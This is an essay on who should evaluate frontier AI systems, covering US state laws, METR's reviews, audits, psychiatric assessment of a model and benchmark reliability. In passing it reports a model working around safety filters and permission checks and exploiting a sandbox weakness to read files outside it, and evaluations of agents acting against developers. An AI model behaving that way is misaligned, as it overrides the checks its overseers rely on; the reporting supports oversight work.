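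The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains a requirement that resembles a licence. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. But the statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and filing it does not depend on whether the model is safe.

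New York could ask for more later. The law creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, and Pozza, Scott and White (2026) point out in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that this office can make rules. The attorney general can also seek penalties of up to one million dollars for a first violation and three million for later ones. The first penalty would be at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that only just reaches the revenue threshold.

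Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires annual audits by an independent third party, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first counts as large, if that is later. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) that the state senate passed requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports similar requirements in the signed act.

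This is a loose standard. A small research group could presumably meet it, as could an accounting firm that had hired a few AI safety researchers. Unlike the state's 1915 commitment law, which named psychologists, the new act names no profession, and its audit rules do not require a public body to approve the auditor. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial auditing. Accountants have had decades to agree on what it means, but AI safety has nothing as settled.

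The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the state's requirements, which largely means publishing a suitable framework and following it. A developer with a weak framework could pass by following it. But the auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior people in charge of safety have real authority, and the auditor could learn a good deal from that.

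The Illinois General Assembly gave auditors access to the unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The developer may forbid them to take notes or make copies, and may require them to read the material on its premises. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy, so the officials who enforce the law may know less than the auditor. The act also bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other and forbids fees that depend on the audit's result.

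### Proposals to license the verifiers

Some legislators want the state to approve private verifiers, as EU countries approve notified bodies. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed that the state designate private organisations to certify AI developers or their models, with some legal protection for those who earned a certificate. None of the three laws above sets up such a scheme. Under one, the state would decide which auditors are competent, a question the Illinois act leaves open, but it would need enough expertise to judge them.

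Congress does not appear to have passed any law requiring approval for general-purpose models. In April 2026, *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reported that Representative Jay Obernolte was still preparing a federal AI bill and that his colleague Sam Liccardo would not co-sponsor it.

### Government testers

The US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the British government's AI Security Institute both test advanced models. Both had "AI Safety Institute" in their names until 2025.

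They test models before release mainly because developers let them. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI wrote that it worked with both institutes and with private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. It had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model and the final release candidates. OpenAI called their work "an additional layer of validation" and said it reported their findings "where possible and relevant".

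Neither institute appears to have the legal power to block a release. A serious warning from one of them could still persuade a developer to wait, since governments can put pressure on a company in other ways. That influence depends as much on current politics as on the test. The institutes' position is a little like that of the psychologists in American child guidance clinics, except that here the developer who makes the decision also made the system being tested.

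### Private evaluators

Private evaluators gained unusually good access to AI companies' models during 2026. Between 16 February and 16 March, METR ran a trial assessment of the risk that AI agents used internally by their developers would act against those developers' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the working text a model produces before it answers.

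METR also saw confidential material when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists a version of the report with five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public one, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark the conclusions that depended on confidential material. Its report on the four companies also told readers that the redactions had hidden nothing important to its conclusions unless it noted otherwise. Readers cannot check this, but it is much better than redacting a report without explanation.

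METR published its original review and an updated one that anticipated changes to Anthropic's report. It promised to update the review again if any changes in the new public version materially affected its opinions.

A bank examiner works for a regulator that can order a bank to change its practices. METR can only report what it finds, and it sees confidential material only if the developer agrees.

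When a review is published may matter more than whether a few lines are missing. METR's page on the February risk report is dated 8 May, more than two months after the report. If a developer releases a model in the meantime, the public gets the review too late to influence the release.

METR has now assessed models from several leading developers, which helps it compare them but also makes the quality of outside scrutiny depend heavily on one organisation. None of the laws described above required a public authority to approve METR for this work.

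### Medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise most medical devices of moderate or high risk, including software-only devices, before a company can market them. The riskiest devices need evidence that they are safe and effective, usually from clinical studies. Most AI devices have gone through an easier route, called 510(k), in which the company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. A device can therefore be cleared without a trial showing that it improves patients' outcomes.

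The FDA's reviewers include doctors, engineers and statisticians. They judge a device for the use that the company states, which makes the safety question manageable. For example, they can ask how often a program misses a bleed on a brain scan and how much harm a missed bleed does. They have no such list of questions for a general-purpose model, which a doctor might use for a diagnosis and a lawyer for a contract. A chatbot can answer medical questions without approval as a medical device if its maker does not intend it for medical use, although patients may rely on its answers just as much.

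In the EU, notified bodies assess all but the lowest-risk medical devices and can refuse the certificate a manufacturer needs. They have done this for decades, but the Commission still found it necessary to regulate how they do it. *EU implements new rules on uniform procedural requirements for notified body assessments* (Roy, 2026) describes an implementing regulation of 5 May 2026 that is meant to give manufacturers more certainty in dealing with these bodies. Like the French Parliament in 1909, the EU gave its examiners authority without first making their procedures uniform.

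### Certificates for management systems

A company can also obtain a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its work on AI. Independent certification companies issue the certificates after auditing the organisation. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes the standard jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), does not issue them.

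A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (2025), applies to the certifiers. It adds AI-specific requirements, including some for auditors' competence, to the general rules for companies that certify management systems. National accreditation bodies can then check the certifiers against it. This is the most complete answer so far to who certifies the certifiers, and the standard is more specific about expertise than the Illinois act.

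But the certificate is about the organisation. An auditor might confirm, without testing any model, that a company has a procedure for testing its models, assigns someone to run it and corrects the problems it finds. A well-managed company can still sell an unreliable system. The standard is also voluntary, although a customer may insist on a certificate before signing a contract. Holding one does not by itself create a presumption that a company complies with the EU's AI Act.

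### Who holds which power

| Body | Power | Required expertise | Legal basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Provider of most listed high-risk systems in the EU | Declares its own system compliant | No outside assessor | AI Act, from December 2027 |
| EU notified body | Grants or refuses a certificate | Experience of the relevant AI, data and computing | AI Act and product laws |
| European Commission, through its AI Office | Investigates, fines, orders withdrawal | Technical staff; no set qualification | AI Act |
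| New York's AI office | Registers developers and makes rules | None specified | RAISE Act, from January 2027 |
| Auditor in Illinois | Reports on a developer's compliance | "Demonstrated competence", with access to AI safety specialists | SB 315, from 2028 |
| CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute | Test models, mostly before release | Set by each institute | Agreements with developers |
| Private evaluators such as METR | Test models or review risk reports | None set by law | Developers' consent |
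| FDA | Permits or refuses the sale of a medical device | Medical, engineering and statistical reviewers | Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certifier | Certifies an organisation's management of AI | Auditor competence under ISO/IEC 42006 | Voluntary standards |

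## What can engineers, auditors, regulators and measurement specialists each judge?

Few AI laws specify which profession should assess AI systems. Illinois requires "demonstrated competence" from its auditors, and the EU requires notified bodies to have experience of the relevant technology, but an engineer, an accountant or a statistician could try to meet either requirement. Developers' engineers, outside technical evaluators, assurance firms, domain regulators and measurement specialists already do some of this work, and a psychiatrist tried it in 2026.

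### The engineers who built the model

According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), some developers argue that they can test their models better than outsiders can because they know them best. They know, for instance, how to phrase a task so that the model performs as well as it can. This is a good argument when the test is for dangerous abilities, because an evaluator who phrases the task badly may conclude that a model can't write a working cyberattack when it can.

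Engineers also see the model in daily use. A *system card* is a developer's published report on its tests of a new model. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, Anthropic wrote that it had run most of the evaluations itself. It had also monitored internal use and found the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the monitored responses. An outsider would probably have missed this, because even at a rate of exactly 0.01 per cent, someone who read 1,000 responses would have only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing any cases.

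However, an outside tester saw the same model use a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed test environment, to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. Engineers are worst at seeing what they did not think to test, and they usually want the launch to go ahead. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded its caveats, noting that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

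Defenders of in-house testing can answer that a conflict of interest is a reason to check the engineers' work, not to do without it. An outsider can repeat a test that an engineer designed. But repeating tests only helps with those the developer discloses, and the outsider has to be skilled enough to notice what is missing.

### Outside evaluators

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written for the state's governor, argues for having outsiders look for risks. It says that thousands of people are willing to do this, far more than any developer employs, and that they have more varied backgrounds than the developers' staff and no commercial ties to the company.

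It is hard to find evaluators who are numerous, diverse and independent and who also have deep access to AI systems. The thousands of people who test these systems mostly use the same public product as everyone else, while only a few organisations, such as METR, have seen confidential material. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews earlier research on the problem. Developers decide who gets access and in what form, and researchers who probe a model without permission risk losing their accounts or receiving legal threats. Most evaluators work in well-resourced places and few are from the Global South, so the hoped-for diversity is mostly missing.

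Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, give the most detailed account of what outsiders could learn with better access. They propose four "AI Assurance Levels". The costs are their own loose estimates:

| Level | Length and cost | What auditors can find | What they would miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents | Abilities that need skilled prompting; any deliberate concealment |
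| 2 | Several months; $1 million or more | Careless safety work; cherry-picked results | Problems in areas they did not sample; undisclosed training runs |
| 3 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception |
| 4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Even fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

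They recommend the first level for all advanced developers and, fairly soon, the second for the leading ones. They think nobody can yet carry out the other two levels.

At the first level, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value and may miss abilities that only skilled prompting brings out. Engineers say they are better at finding those abilities. Their argument therefore has some force against first-level audits, but less against evaluators who get months of access, the developer's own test results and technical help.

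Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They would gain if audits became compulsory, much as Binet would have gained from a new psychological examination. But they are unusually frank about how little a short audit can establish, which makes the paper more persuasive.

### Accountants and assurance firms

Brundage and colleagues include accounting firms and law firms among the possible auditors. Few accountants know how a language model works, but some of the important questions about a developer don't require that knowledge. Suppose a company says that a safety committee approved every model before release. An accountant can compare the dates on the committee's minutes with the release log, interview the members separately and find out whether anyone overruled them. An engineer could do this too, but probably has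 no training in it.

The main weakness is that an accountant could confirm that the committee saw the test results and followed its rules without realising the test would have missed the danger. Brundage and colleagues worry for similar reasons that audits could turn into a "checkbox exercise".

Brundage and colleagues suggest that a large professional firm could hire specialist evaluators as subcontractors, with one lead auditor answerable for the whole audit. This is sensible, and companies already buy security testing in a similar way. But a lead auditor who cannot judge the specialists' work is responsible for it in name only. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, that a lead auditor might be a front for a subcontractor who did the real work.

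### Domain regulators

A regulator of banks or medicines knows the damage failures do in its own field and has dealt with firms that hide them. Some governments already rely on this experience. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 provisions on evaluating AI. Ninety provided for self-assessment and thirty allowed an independent third party, with some allowing either. The independent reviews clustered in financial supervision and data protection, where regulators had required such checks before AI.

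In its 2026 guidance, the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates requires the firms it licenses to have qualified outsiders review their AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* describes this as ordinary supplier management extended to AI.

The example also suggests what a domain regulator can miss. A cybersecurity review may show that customers' data is hard to steal, but not that the model treats loan applicants sensibly. Yearly reviews may be too infrequent. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. A bank regulator is also not responsible for what the same model tells a patient.

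A regulator can make up for its lack of technical staff by requiring firms to hire experts, as the Central Bank did. It then has to decide who counts as "suitably qualified", so it still needs somebody who can assess the experts.

### Specialists in measurement

Psychometricians, who study how to measure people's abilities and traits, are Binet's closest professional successors. They mainly argue that an expert's verdict is worth little unless other experts would agree with it and the test measures what people think it measures. Brundage and colleagues, few of whom are psychometricians, accept much of this and want auditors to check that an evaluation measures the intended ability and resembles real use. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) had earlier proposed an EU body to set such standards and vet the evaluators.

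OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) contains a good example of what measurement adds. Psychiatrists and psychologists judged whether the model's replies to people in serious distress were desirable, and OpenAI reported that they agreed with one another 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Binet and Simon never published a rate of agreement for the Paris certificates.

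A measurement specialist would then ask how much of the agreement was due to chance. If the clinicians approved half of the replies, random judgements would agree 50 per cent of the time, and their 71 per cent agreement would be respectable. If they approved 80 per cent, random judgements made at that rate would agree 68 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent would be hardly better than guessing. OpenAI called the reliability "fair" but did not give the share of replies that the clinicians approved.

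Measurement specialists would also ask what the model adds to what people could already do. Only two of the 136 provisions in the twenty-jurisdiction survey involve testing this.

A psychometrician can find that two psychiatrists disagree about a suicidal patient but can't say which of them is right. Good statistics also can't fix a test that measures the wrong thing. Measurement specialists should therefore work with people who know the subject. They are still needed, because the psychiatrists might not have noticed how often they disagreed if nobody had counted.

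### How the assessors qualify

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) estimated that 12,500 people in Britain worked in AI assurance, which means checking and vouching for AI systems. Independent firms made up a fairly small part of the market. Certificates of competence existed, but the government found their quality hard to establish, and none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body.

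The government worked with the Alan Turing Institute, a research centre, to find out what AI auditors needed to know. They all needed to understand risks, regulation and the sector in which people would use the system. Governance auditors relied more on skills such as leadership and strategy, while those who tested models needed deeper technical knowledge. Firms mostly trained their own auditors, because outside courses were expensive and often of little practical use. There was no clear way to become an AI auditor.

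ICAEW, the accountants' professional body, pointed out in *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* that firms were already selling AI assurance while the government was working out how to improve it. The government considered certifying individual assessors, certifying their methods, or accrediting their firms. It chose to begin with individuals, first through a voluntary code of ethics and a list of skills, and thought it was too early to set up a regulated profession.

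BCS, the chartered institute for IT, called for a register of AI assurance professionals. It now leads the work to create the profession, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*. The AI Security Institute and the National Physical Laboratory, which maintains Britain's standards of physical measurement, lead the work on measurement. At least in these roles, computer scientists and physicists are better placed than psychologists.

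A voluntary certificate could attract as little interest as the American Psychological Association's did in the 1920s, but the prospects look better this time. techUK, a trade association with an interest in encouraging the market, reports that investors have begun to require evidence of assurance and that insurers are taking it into account. UKAS is developing accreditation for companies that certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001.

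Brundage and colleagues propose a more specialised scheme for people who audit the leading developers. A basic certificate would cover AI systems, auditing methods and ethics, and assessors could add endorsements in fields such as cybersecurity or biosecurity. People without a certificate could still do limited technical work, an arrangement rather like the licence for assistants that American psychologists rejected in the 1920s. Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation.

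Their most useful suggestion may be to measure whether auditors given the same evidence reach similar conclusions, and to have a second auditor repeat some audits. A scheme that certified only AI auditors' training would provide no information about their mistakes, a limitation it would share with Wallin's survey of the "Binet testers".

### A psychiatrist's sessions with a model

A clinician can assess what a model tells people in distress, or treat the model itself as something like a patient. The American Psychoanalytic Association's *Machine Psychoanalysis* proposes "developmental assessment" and "quasi-clinical intervention" for AI models. It argues that researchers have rich tools for measuring what AI systems can do but almost none for assessing how they are developing.

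Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that an outside psychiatrist talked to an early version of the model for about 20 hours, in blocks of four to six hours. The model could draw on the whole conversation within a block but remembered nothing from earlier blocks. The psychiatrist used a psychodynamic approach, which looks for unconscious patterns and conflicts behind what a person says.

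The psychiatrist described a "relatively healthy neurotic organization", with a good grasp of reality, strong impulse control, exaggerated worry and compulsive compliance. The main concerns were aloneness, uncertainty about identity and a compulsion to earn its worth. There was no sign of psychosis.

The psychiatrist also wrote a test of 475 prompts. Four hundred of them tried to provoke one of eight psychological defences, such as denial or projection, and the other 75 were controls. Another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the answers:

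| Claude model, newest first | Answers showing a defence |
| --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview | 2% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 4% each |
| Opus 4.1 | 11% |
| Opus 4 | 15% |

On 400 prompts, the difference between 4 and 2 per cent is eight answers, which could be chance. The fall from 15 per cent is far too large to be chance.

The test was more systematic than most of the asylum diagnoses that Binet criticised, because it used fixed prompts, controls and comparisons between models. The interviews were not, and since only one psychiatrist conducted them, nobody knows whether a second would have described the model the same way. Anthropic also did not report checking the AI scorer against human clinicians.

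It is even less clear what the findings mean. Psychiatrists have long experience of how patients who deny their problems go on to behave, but they have no such experience with language models. Anthropic called the assessment exploratory and said its practical implications were hard to predict, but still suggested that the model was likely to evaluate its own reasoning accurately. In the same card, Anthropic reported that the model often mistook correlation for causation when diagnosing faults in live computer systems and did not correct itself. These observations do not strictly contradict each other, but anyone deciding whether to let the model run a computer system should give much more weight to the engineers' observation about diagnosing faults.

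Relying on what a model reports about itself is also a problem. The research group Eleos AI conducted 259 interviews and ran automated tests for the same card. Among harmless tasks, the model's stated preferences only weakly predicted which tasks it chose. After a year of philosophical and psychoanalytic conversations with Claude, one psychotherapist concluded in *Apparent Introspection in Claude* that the conversations showed how easily people project a mind onto fluent language.

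Anthropic does not seem to have made the psychiatrist's assessment routine. Neither the September card nor the June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists one in its contents. Both cover the model's possible welfare mainly through automated interviews, stated preferences and signs of distress in its output. In June, Anthropic noted that Mythos 5's output repeatedly included requests to check its self-reports against evidence of its internal states.

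Clinicians are much better qualified to judge a model's replies to patients. In the 2025 exercise, OpenAI's psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable ones from a new version of GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. This shows improvement, but a hospital cannot learn from it how often the new model still fails. Clinicians can also do such work independently. Sentio's *Original Research* (2025), from a Californian therapist-training programme, studied models' replies to people in mental-health crises.

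Developers do not always use clinicians as graders. For an October 2025 addendum to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI used language models to score whether replies about mental health broke its rules. For a 2026 card on its August update, OpenAI ran its mental-health tests on the models' lowest reasoning settings, since most people use those. This was a good choice, because testing the most careful setting would have made the product look better than it is for most users.

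### A hospital chatbot

Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and then advises them to call an ambulance, see a doctor within a day, or wait. The hospital has at least five questions to answer before it lets patients use it:

| Question | Who can answer it | What they need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the advice stay the same when a patient rewords a symptom? | Engineers and outside evaluators | The exact version that patients will use |
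| Is the advice medically right? | Emergency doctors and triage nurses, with measurement specialists to check their agreement | Realistic conversations, which each clinician rates separately |
| Do real patients understand the advice and follow it? | Clinical researchers and statisticians | A trial against the hospital's existing service |
| Can the hospital trace a mistake and correct it? | Auditors | Logs, complaints and records of every update |
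| How many missed emergencies are acceptable? | No technical profession | A decision by people who answer to patients |

Developers have published more on medical accuracy than on any other question. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that doctors have reviewed more than 700,000 sample replies for qualities such as accuracy, completeness and appropriate caution. Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements* covers the failures that matter most for this chatbot, including missing the warning signs of an emergency, failing to send people to a doctor and not asking for more information.

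A high score may still mislead the hospital. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that doctors tested the product in 6,924 conversations before its launch and rated 99.6 per cent of the responses safe and accurate. If that means one rating per conversation, about 28 responses did not get that rating. The users were doctors, who could recognise a bad answer and ignore it, but a frightened patient might follow it.

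Patients also leave things out. A man might type that he has indigestion and not mention that the pain has spread to his arm. A doctor who reads the conversation later could approve the chatbot's advice to wait, because it was reasonable given what the man wrote. To find such errors, researchers would have to follow patients after the conversation. They could randomly assign people to the chatbot or the hospital's telephone line, then count how many in each group reached emergency care too late.

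Wider effects are harder to see from inside the hospital. If the chatbot sends too many people to the emergency department, patients who never used it will wait longer, and other hospitals may become busier too. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) argues that governments and other third parties are often best placed to study these effects, although the companies that run an application may hold the data on how people use it.

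An auditor would check whether the version that passed these tests is the one patients are using. If the supplier updates the model in March, the clinical results from January may no longer apply. The auditor can find out whether the hospital knew about the update and repeated the tests, but would need clinicians to judge whether the new advice is good. A medical regulator can demand all these answers and, where the law allows, refuse permission.

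The question of acceptable risk remains even if everyone does this work perfectly. Suppose the hospital expects 10,000 conversations a year and can choose between two settings. With the first, the chatbot misses 10 emergencies and sends 1,000 people to the emergency department unnecessarily. With the second, it misses 4 and sends 2,500. The second setting catches 6 more emergencies but leads to 1,500 more unnecessary visits, or 250 for each additional emergency caught.

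Engineers can build either setting, statisticians can say how certain the numbers are, and doctors can describe what happens to a patient whose heart attack goes untreated for six hours. Their expertise doesn't settle whether catching one more emergency is worth 250 wasted visits, because that depends on how much people value avoiding a rare disaster compared with sparing many others a smaller burden.

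Doctors make such choices every day, but usually for one patient at a time, whom they can examine and ask. The chatbot's setting fixes the choice in advance for thousands of strangers. Health economists could convert both harms into a common unit, such as years of healthy life, but somebody has to decide whether a year counts equally for everyone and how much the hospital should spend to save one. The hospital's board or a public authority could decide this after hearing from patients, and should publish the error rates it accepts so that people can object to them.

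## Are AI tests reliable enough to take the decision out of experts' hands?

An AI test score can settle only a few narrow decisions by itself. If the tests were reliable enough, a hospital could compare a chatbot's score with a required score and would hardly need engineers, auditors or doctors to argue about it. Binet and Simon hoped for something like this when they offered a graded scale in place of the asylum doctor's impression. They wanted doctors to define their terms clearly, different examiners to reach the same verdict, children to be compared with normal children, and labels to match how the children got on. AI tests in 2026 meet these demands better than the Paris certificates did, mainly because people can count the errors.

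### Does the test define what it measures?

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and found 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A language model cut these to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then read those and kept the ones that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

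About 78 per cent of the benchmarks defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Researchers disagree about what "harmlessness" means, for example, much as the alienists disagreed about *imbecile*. That leaves about 41 per cent of the benchmarks with a definition that most researchers would accept.

Other weaknesses were more common. Just under half of the papers offered no evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers said it did. About a third compared the models with people, and fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, although a lead of two answers on a hundred questions could easily be luck. Bean and colleagues also warn about benchmarks that reuse existing exams. An exam that forbids calculators uses numbers chosen to be easy to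 work with, so a model that does well on it may make mistakes with larger ones.

The papers date from 2024 or earlier, so newer benchmarks may be better. Two reviewers read each of 46 papers, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, they would give the same answer about 76 per cent of the time. The review's percentages are therefore slightly imprecise, but the general picture is probably right.

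One way to check a definition is to compare different tests of the same ability. Models that do well on one test of mathematical reasoning should do well on the others, and scores on these tests should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores for unrelated abilities. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces both requirements to a 1955 psychology paper. In the 2025 review, about 35 per cent of the papers compared their benchmark with others that measured something similar.

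Governments now give much the same advice. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to define precisely what they are measuring before they run any tests, and to check automatic grading against human judgement. It also warns that automatic grading can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily. This is a danger for anyone who wants to replace experts with a score, because the things that are hardest to score may matter most.

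### Would another examiner get the same result?

The nearest AI equivalent of comparing the Paris doctors' certificates is a joint test by nine government offices, described in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). In one half of the exercise, the British, EU and Australian offices ran the same two hacking benchmarks on two unnamed models. In each task, an AI agent had ten attempts to find a hidden string of text in a computer system.

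The offices then varied the settings. Neither rewording the instructions nor removing one of the agent's tools made a significant difference, but one model got worse when the testers made its output more random. The choice of benchmark mattered far more than any setting. The stronger model solved about two thirds of the tasks on the easier benchmark and about a tenth on the harder one, so an official who asked how good it was at hacking could have received two very different answers.

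The offices had chosen a common setup because they wanted to learn which settings matter. We therefore can't tell from the exercise how far they would have agreed if each had designed its own test.

Even with a fixed setup, the result of one attempt was a poor predictor of the next. On the easier benchmark, one model had mixed results on 49 per cent of the tasks, passing on some attempts and failing on others, and the other model had mixed results on 57 per cent. A tester who ran each task once would have recorded many of these tasks as simply passed or failed. The uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off, which suggests that five attempts would have been nearly as good as ten.

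Some failures were the testers' fault. The instructions for one task named a file "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment, such as missing files, in 40 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 13 per cent of the other's. A better agent could probably have worked around many of them. The testers found these problems by reading what the agents had done, and could not have found them from the scores alone.

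The other half of the exercise tested agents for fraud and leaks of private information in nine languages. People and two language models graded the same runs. Depending on the language, one model disagreed with the people in 15 to 36 per cent of cases and the other in 23 to 41 per cent. The models were usually more lenient. In one task, the agent was asked to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the grading models classed the request as harmless. But the people also disagreed with each other about some runs, for instance over whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. Some of the disagreement between people and models may therefore come from the human graders.

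The software around a model can change a result even more. A *harness* is the program that runs a model through a test and controls what the model carries over from one step to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on unfamiliar games that come without instructions. The model's best score was 62.7 per cent with a standard harness, where it had to rely on its own visible notes, and 99.9 per cent with one that preserved its hidden reasoning between steps.

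Both figures are correct. The standard harness compares companies fairly, and the other better shows what a customer could get from this model. ARC Prize now publishes both. A hospital would need the figure for the setup it plans to use, which may not be the supplier's headline score.

Published test results can also change. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), early versions of OpenAI's launch page for the same model listed its hallucination rate, which measures how often it makes things up, as 4.2 per cent. About two hours later the page listed 2 per cent, and the figure for the previous model had fallen from 12.2 to 9.4 per cent. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the available model's performance. The new model looked much better than the old one either way, but a customer with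 a limit of 3 per cent would have rejected it on the first figure and accepted it on the second.

### Right once and right every time

Most benchmarks report how often a model is right on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models are right every time. It used 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, one original and three close variants. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

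The strict score is the chance that a model gets all sixteen answers right when it answers each of a group's four questions four times. Suppose a model tries each question six times and gets one of its 24 answers wrong. If we pick four of the six answers to that question at random, the chance of leaving out the wrong one is one in three. That single error therefore cuts the group's score from 100 to 33 per cent.

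The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on one try, but averaged only 85.8 per cent on the strict score. Further down the ranking the gap is much wider:

| Model | Right on one try | Right all sixteen times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

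The strict score is harsh, but the best models did better on it than they would have if their errors had been random, because their mistakes were concentrated on particular questions. With random errors, a model that was right 97 per cent of the time would get sixteen answers in a row right only about 61 per cent of the time (0.97 to the power of 16).

On average across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try, and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes. A tester who asks each question once will catch the first kind of error and miss much of the second. A hospital should worry more about the second kind, because its staff could try the chatbot for a week without seeing an error, and patients could still get wrong answers later.

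These figures do not measure how often the models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a group of mostly older models had got wrong. The researchers all work for Google, and a Google model graded the answers, but OpenAI's models ranked first and second. When the researchers had a Claude model audit the answers marked wrong, it flagged only 3 per cent as possibly right.

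### Compared with whom?

AI testers increasingly measure what ordinary people can do, a standard Binet and Simon thought the doctors lacked. Kelly and colleagues had four people attempt each of the original questions without a calculator or a search engine. On the questions kept for the final test, a person was right 90.8 per cent of the time, less often than the best models were on one try.

This makes the people look somewhat better than they are, because Kelly and colleagues had dropped any question that fewer than three of the four could solve. The people also didn't have to answer sixteen times. A tired person counting mugs might well fail the strict test, so we can't say from this study whether people are more consistent than the best models.

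The study also gives a reason to distrust any single number for a model's ability. People did worst on mathematical questions and best on questions about pictures, and the models did the reverse. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so models tended to do worse where people did better. Binet and Simon could sum up a child's ability as a mental age because most children master the tasks in roughly the same order. A mental age for a language model would mislead people. A pharmacist who had watched a model solve advanced equations would expect it to be able to count the tablets in a photograph, but counting objects was one of the things the models did worst.

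ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public before it launched its games, ten times as many people as the children Binet and Simon tested for their 1905 norms. GPT-6 Astra, with the more helpful harness, needed fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels. The human standard is good, but the test has already lost much of its use for ranking the best models. Every leading model scored below 1 per cent when the games came out, according to R&D World, and the best one now scores almost 100 per cent. Norms for children also go out of date, but this takes decades.

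### From the test to the patient

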